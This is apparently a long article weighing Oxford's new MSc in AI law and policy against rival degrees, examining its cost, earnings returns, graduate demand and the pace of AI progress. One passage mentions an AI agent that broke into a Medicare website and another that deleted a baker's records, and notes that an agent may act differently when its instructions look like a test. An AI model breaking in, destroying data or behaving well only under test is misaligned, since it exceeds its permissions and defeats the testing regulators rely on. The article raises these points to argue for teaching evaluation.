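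Oxford's degree is also the only one led by a politics department. Imperial teaches policy and cites links with British regulators and the European Commission, but it teaches the subject through markets and competition. If a dominant supplier overcharges councils, an economist can show it, but a political scientist is more likely to ask why the government has known for years and done nothing. Robodebt made it important to ask why governments fail to act on problems they know about.

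The timetable may decide which degree people with jobs choose. Cambridge students attend four teaching weeks, or 20 weekdays, between September 2027 and September 2028, and join online discussions on some Fridays. Full-time employees in Britain are entitled to at least 28 days of paid leave, including public holidays, so they would use most of it for the teaching weeks unless their employers helped. That is still much less time away from work than a full year. Students from abroad can attend the Cambridge weeks as visitors. Queen Mary's degree also has a two-year part-time version, according to Whatuni's *LLM AI and the Law*, but the Oxford and Imperial degrees are full-time only.

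### Little on the most capable models

None of the four universities lists a compulsory module on the safety of the most capable AI models. Cambridge includes safety among the topics of its second module, along with the relationship between AI's near-term and long-term challenges. Queen Mary has a module on security, and Oxford will teach students about large language models. Course descriptions are short, so a lecturer may spend several weeks on a topic that the description omits, but the universities evidently did not think the safety of the most capable models would attract applicants.

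It involves different problems from the housing software. Before allowing a company to release an agent like the one that broke into the Medicare website, a regulator would want to know what the agent can do, whether it will stay within its instructions and whether anyone can stop it. If the company reports that the agent did nothing forbidden in 1,000 tests, the regulator has to ask whether the tests were enough like real use. Unlike a benefits letter, which is the same in a test as it is afterwards, an agent may behave differently if something in its instructions looks like a test. A student who has learned only about bias and data protection might not think to ask how realistic the tests were.

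Imperial's elective in Formal Methods for Safe AI comes closest to filling the gap. Students learn to describe precisely what an AI system must never do, then check mathematically whether it could. For the agent that deleted the baker's records, the rule might be that it never deletes a file unless a copy exists elsewhere. In a technique called model checking, a program examines every state the system could reach and looks for one that breaks the rule. With 20 files, each copied, uncopied or deleted, there are 3^20 combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Good software can handle that many, often by checking large groups at once.

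Nobody can list the states of a large language model in this way, because it accepts almost any text and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers. The technique is more useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that allows or blocks a deletion command the model generates. So the elective covers a valuable part of the subject, but a regulator would also need to understand how developers test and monitor the models themselves.

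Universities have fair reasons to concentrate on topics other than the most advanced AI. At the launch of the Cambridge degree, Stephen Cave, the research centre's executive director, said that many risks from AI were "much more immediate than a robot revolt", and the course was designed around problems such as bias and surveillance. Most graduates will probably deal with recruitment software and office assistants. Simple software can also do great harm, as Robodebt did, and material about the latest models quickly goes out of date.

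The risks that seemed remote in 2021 are less remote since the Medicare breach, and graduates who join a regulator may have to judge what AI developers say about their own models. Three or four compulsory weeks on how developers test and contain these models would take little time from the rest of the course. Learning the details would matter less than learning what counts as good evidence.

The degrees also teach little about how to find out whether AI improves a public service. Imperial has an elective on cause and effect, which still needs the university's approval, and the Cambridge methods module includes the social sciences. Oxford may do better because computational social science ought to include comparison groups and trials, though the university has not said that it will. A graduate could know the AI Act in detail and still read that an AI assistant saves staff 26 minutes a day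 without asking how the saving was measured.

### Other choices at Oxford

Oxford also offers alternatives. DPIR will launch a second one-year degree in October 2027, described in the University of Oxford's *MSc in Politics of Global Challenges*. It covers AI and technology alongside other themes such as climate change, migration and the decline of democracies. It may suit a student who is interested in AI mainly as a cause of political change and does not want to program. Practising lawyers can take a three-day course in April 2027 for £3,600 plus accommodation, according to the University of Oxford's *Advanced Programme AI Law and Policy*, but it does not lead to a degree.

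The most technical alternative is the University of Oxford's *MSc in AI for Business*, a part-time degree for people who work between engineering and management. The Department of Computer Science offers it with the Saïd Business School and is inviting applications for 2027. Students take ten subjects over two to four years, including at least four in machine learning and two in business uses of AI. Each subject takes about 150 hours, including a week of teaching in Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Course Information Sheet for entry in 2026-27* (2025). Students also attend a one-week project course and write a dissertation.

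Four machine-learning subjects total 600 hours, while a student on the new MSc would spend 450 hours on computing if it took up a quarter of her year. But governance is optional on the business degree, so a student could finish it without studying the subject.

The University of Oxford's *AI Governance* lists the option's topics as the ways AI systems fail, theories of ethics, bias, privacy, the EU's AI Act, international standards, the management of AI within organisations, and AI's effects on jobs. Students must already have a good understanding of the main AI methods. A lawyer on the business degree would therefore probably have to take some machine learning first, whereas the new MSc will let lawyers begin with the law and learn the computing during the year. The option's topics lean towards what a company should do to use AI responsibly, and don't include judicial review or elections.

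The business degree costs more. In 2026–27, the registration fee is £21,390 for home students and £30,330 for overseas students, and both pay another £3,280 per module, according to the University of Oxford's *Fees*. Ten modules bring the total to £54,190 for home students and £63,130 for overseas students, before any increases during the course. A home student would pay £19,340 more than for the new MSc, but could keep her job. The business degree could still be cheaper for her if a year away from work would cost her more than £19,340 in take-home pay, depending on her travel costs and how much unpaid leave she needs for the 11 weeks in Oxford.

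## Demand for graduates and the return on the fee

DPIR said in Oxford University's August announcement that demand for this expertise is growing, but gave no figures to support this. A student about to give up a year's salary needs to know how many employers will pay extra for this degree, and for how long.

### Surveys of the profession

The most direct evidence comes from a survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body that sells training and certificates, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. According to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, as were more than 85% of those that used AI. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that 49% of participants said people in their organisation did not understand its obligations.

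These figures suggest that many organisations have AI governance work to do, but the work may not lead to new jobs. If 77 of 100 companies are working on AI governance, and 60 of them give the work to a privacy officer or lawyer they already employ while 17 hire somebody, there are 17 new jobs. The figure also covers only one year, so it can't show growth. Both sponsors gain if companies believe they need more AI governance. IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025) says in its summary that the field "has proved its value to organizations".

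Rising pay would be a better sign of a shortage, because employers who can't find people usually have to offer more. IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* draws on a salary survey of more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries, taken in March and April 2025. This was the first edition to cover AI governance salaries, so there was no earlier figure to compare them with.

Legal duties may not protect jobs in AI governance, because employers in the neighbouring field of privacy have evidently cut staff while their duties remained. ISACA, another association that sells certificates, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026*. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier, though part of the drop could be because different people answered each year.

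Demand also depends on politics. The EU's AI Act should create work for people trained to oversee high-risk systems, though the proposed delay would postpone some of it. For IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), nearly 600 people working in privacy, AI governance and related fields each chose the three most important risks from a list of 22. The top ten included the risk of politicians giving governance a lower priority.

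Counting job advertisements would come closer to testing DPIR's statement, but someone would have to read them, because a search for "AI governance" will find both a regulator's full-time post and a bank risk manager's job in which AI is one of a dozen duties. Counting the graduates with suitable degrees would also help. If openings rose from 100 to 150 a year while the number of these graduates rose from 100 to 300, each graduate's chances would halve even though demand had grown by half.

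Public employers matter most to DPIR's case, and some of them need skills that the MSc will teach only briefly. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. A graduate with perhaps 450 hours of computing would struggle to design those tests, though she might be good at explaining the results to a minister. The most useful data on regulators would be how many people they hire for AI work each year and what those people studied. A regulator may badly need such staff but be unable to hire them, because the government sets its budget.

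### What a master's degree adds to pay

People with postgraduate degrees earn more than other graduates. The Department for Education's *Graduate labour market statistics* put median full-time salaries in England in 2024 at £47,000 for postgraduates, including people with doctorates, and £42,000 for people with only a bachelor's degree. The department's *Graduate outcomes (LEO)* compares people five years after they finished studying. In the 2018–19 tax year, those with a taught master's earned a median of £32,800 and those with a first degree £27,400.

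Neither gap measures the effect of the degree itself, because master's graduates are usually older than bachelor's graduates five years after finishing, and tend to have had better academic results before starting the master's. In the latest official release, *Graduate labour market outcomes (LEO)* (2026), the Department for Education warns against treating comparisons between levels of qualification as cause and effect.

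In *The earnings returns to postgraduate degrees in the UK*, Britton, Buscha and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the effect of a postgraduate degree on earnings from differences between the people who take one and those who don't. They linked university and tax records for just over a million graduates from the UK, nearly all of whom started university between 1993 and 2003. They estimated how much more people with a master's earned at 35 than people with only a bachelor's, then repeated the comparison among increasingly similar people.

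| Graduates compared were alike in | Women with a master's | Men with a master's |
|---|---|---|
| Age and year only | +7.2% | +7.0% |
| Also ethnicity and home area | +6.9% | +7.1% |
| Also class of bachelor's degree | +5.6% | +2.3% |
| Also subject of bachelor's degree | +3.0% | +0.9% |
| Also university | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Most of the apparent benefit of a master's therefore came from differences between the people who took one and those who didn't. The researchers worried that they had no school results for these graduates, so they checked a younger group whose results they did have. Adding those results made almost no difference.

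Some differences between people don't appear in any record. The estimates are too high if master's students are more ambitious than their classmates, and too low if they care more about interesting work than about money. The researchers also had no data on hours worked, so women's higher return may partly reflect longer hours.

Returns vary widely by subject around these averages. A master's in law, business or economics raised women's earnings by 15% or more, while one in English lowered them by about 15%. For men, only those three subjects and engineering had clearly positive returns. Politics did not, which matters here because the MSc is half run by a politics department.

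The return also depended on what the student had studied before. Women with a bachelor's degree in English earned nearly 20% more if they switched to a master's in science, technology, law, economics or business. Women with a law degree earned 17% more after a master's in law, but 15% less after one in an unrelated field. These results are somewhat encouraging for English graduates, but harder to apply to law graduates, who can't be sure whether employers will see the MSc as a law degree or a change of field. Some law master's courses also include training required to practise law, which may have raised the law figures. The MSc doesn't include this training.

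Britton and colleagues left out overseas students, people who started university after 21 and anyone who took a master's after 30. Many of the professionals Oxford hopes to attract belong to one of these groups. Researchers could study such people by comparing each person's pay before and after the degree, as Altonji and Zhong did in the United States. This removes the effect of any fixed characteristic, including ambition. Britton and colleagues decided against the method because few British students work before a master's, but it would suit a class of experienced lawyers and civil servants.

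### The sum for two students

Both students in this example are invented. The home student earns £34,000, the 2024 median for graduates aged 21 to 30 in full-time work. She takes home £28,000 after income tax and National Insurance, but before any pension contribution or student loan repayment. The overseas student takes home the equivalent of £15,000 in her own country and spends £9,000 of it on living costs.

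The University of Oxford's *Living costs* puts a single student's costs at £16,860 to £25,260 for twelve months in 2026–27, and suggests allowing for rises of about 4% a year. With a 4% rise, the midpoint for 2027–28 is about £21,900. Both students would have paid for food and rent anyway, so the table adds only the extra living costs to the fee and the lost pay. It assumes that the home student's living costs don't change.

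| | Home student | Overseas student |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | £34,850 | £52,630 |
| Living costs in Oxford | £21,900 | £21,900 |
| Lost take-home pay | £28,000 | £15,000 |
| Living costs she would have had anyway | −£21,900 | −£9,000 |
| Total cost | £62,850 | £80,530 |
| Extra take-home pay needed each year for ten years | £6,285 | £8,053 |

The home student keeps 72p of each extra pound she earns, so she needs a rise of about £8,700 before tax, or 26%. If she could otherwise have earned 3% a year on the money, she needs about £10,200. Someone who goes straight from a bachelor's degree to the MSc gives up slightly less. *Graduate labour market remains buoyant, although degree apprentices enjoy greater pay growth* (Heffernan, 2026) gives a median starting salary of £31,000 for graduate trainees at 46 employers in September 2025. On that salary the total falls by about £2,200.

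A 26% rise is more than most master's degrees seem to produce. If the MSc raised the home student's pay by 20%, roughly the return for the best-paid subjects, she would recover the cost in about 13 years, or sooner if her salary grew. If it raised her pay by only 1.5%, the average for women, she would never recover the cost.

The overseas student needs her take-home pay to rise by more than half. She also has to pay for a visa and 18 months of the immigration health surcharge, costs that the table leaves out. A job in Britain may help less than she expects. At £37,000, the median for young postgraduates, she would take home about £30,200, twice what she earned before. But if living in Britain still cost her £21,900 a year, she would have only about £2,300 a year more to spare than she had at home.

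The public sector offers the lowest starting salaries in Heffernan's figures, so a graduate who pays her own fee will find it hardest to recover the cost in public-sector jobs, which DPIR put first on its list. This matters little to someone whose employer pays the fee and her salary, or who wants the work enough to accept lower pay. The pay figures also leave out whatever the public gains from a better regulator.

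### Cheaper ways to learn

The home student's £62,850 would pay for 17 places on Oxford's three-day course in AI law and policy. Oxford aims the course at senior legal professionals, who can count it towards the training their profession expects each year. Oxford University Innovation's *AI University Public Sector* (2026) describes an OLTEP module for lawyers in public bodies that is also suitable for policymakers. The module is open to people at any stage of their careers and leads to a certificate. The UNESCO course for judges and court staff, which Cherwell covered in July, is free.

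A council lawyer who has to review one piece of housing software would probably do better with a short course than with a year away from work. The course can teach her the current rules and what to ask the supplier. But it gives her little practice in building a tool and finding out that it fails, and it will not do much for someone who wants to leave law for technology policy and knows nobody in the field.

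Professional certificates give employers a quick way to check that a candidate knows the main laws and standards. The higher pay of certificate holders, which sellers may cite, is weak evidence that a certificate raises pay, as are the raw figures for master's degrees. An experienced privacy officer is more likely than a trainee to have an employer who will pay for the exam, and she already earned more before taking it.

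Learning at work costs employees the least, and it gives them real contracts and complaints to deal with, which a course can only imitate. But judging by the IAPP survey, it is hard to find a colleague who knows enough to teach them.

Fellowships in AI policy usually pay people to spend a few months to two years doing research or working in government or a think tank. For those who can get a place, they are financially much better than a degree. But a list of former fellows in impressive jobs shows very little about what the fellowship did for them. Suppose a fellowship takes 20 of 1,000 applicants, and 15 of them later work in AI policy. The useful comparison is with the 20 applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 12 of those also found such jobs, only about three fellows got theirs because of the fellowship.

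Oxford could make the same comparison for the MSc if it kept in touch with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Either way, it will have to wait for results, because the national Graduate Outcomes survey contacts people 15 months after they finish. The first MSc students should finish in autumn 2028, so they would answer it around the end of 2029. Official earnings data take even longer and group courses by subject, so they may never show this course separately.

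### Will the syllabus be out of date?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on 20 November 2026 that AI "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold during the twelve-month MSc.

The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend continued, the figure would be about 225 hours when the first students arrived in October 2027 and more than 2,200 when they finished, which is longer than most people work in a year. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where answers are relatively easy to check, so progress in drafting policy may be slower. The trend may also slow. But even at half that speed, with a doubling every 7.2 months, models would handle tasks three times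 as long at the end of the course as at the start.

Anything the students learn about the limits of particular models will probably be out of date before they graduate, as will much of the practical advice on writing code. A three-day course has an advantage here because its teachers can rewrite it the week before it starts.

Legal knowledge also goes out of date. What a student learned in 2024 about how British data protection law treated automated decisions was no longer correct by February 2026. Legal reasoning lasts longer than specific rules. The old principle that decision-makers must ignore irrelevant factors is as useful for challenging a model's decision as an official's. Statistical methods also last, since the calculation that exposed the false fraud alerts works for any software.

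Institutional design also changes slowly, since governments have been deciding for centuries who should check whom. A student who understands why the tribunals could not stop Robodebt could look for the same weakness in a regulator set up in 2035.

Fast progress could still undermine some of the slower-changing material. Human review is realistic if an officer has 50 files to read, but much less so if an agent has done a year's work overnight. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach as it happened. Students will need to learn which institutions depend on people keeping up with machines, and the departments will have to keep revising that part of the course. They can do so fairly easily, since they already plan to approve the electives each year and the Capstone teams can use whatever tools are current.

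### Will AI do the junior work?

Law firms have traditionally given junior staff much of the work that AI can now help with, such as legal research, checking company documents and sifting evidence. Some firms in the Oxford interviews apparently found it cheaper to use juniors than to develop software, but that is a weaker reason to hire them now that firms can buy a general-purpose model instead.

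Junior policy officials spend much of their time summarising reports and writing first drafts. Suppose one spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on this work, and AI cuts that to five hours but adds five hours of checking. Her week's work now takes 30 hours. The work of four such officials takes 120 hours instead of 160, so their manager can get it done with three.

The manager might keep all four and ask them for more work. If analysis costs less, ministers may want more of it, and if companies and campaigners use AI to write longer responses to consultations, somebody in government has to deal with them. Employers still seem to want graduates. Heffernan expected graduate schemes to remain popular, though starting pay had risen slowly. But those employers had hired their trainees by September 2025, and students on the MSc won't be looking for work until 2028.

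Since the High Court's ruling on lawyers who cited invented cases, a law firm needs a qualified person to answer for every citation. This gives the firm a reason to keep the solicitor who signs a document, but less reason to hire the trainee who used to draft it. If firms stop hiring trainees, they will eventually run out of people with enough experience to sign, but each firm can hope that its competitors will do the training.

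People who already have a career are in a stronger position than new graduates. A housing lawyer who returns to her council after the MSc can already recognise a wrong decision, and will also know how to test the software that makes it. A 22-year-old with the same degree will compete for the kind of work that AI does best. The Capstone Project may help her, because she can show an employer something she tested and explain where it failed. She will also need experience practising law or policy, and the MSc can't guarantee her a first job.

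The ten-year calculation assumed that the degree would keep raising the home student's pay until 2038. If AI removed that advantage after five years, she would need an extra £17,700 a year before tax, more than half her old salary.
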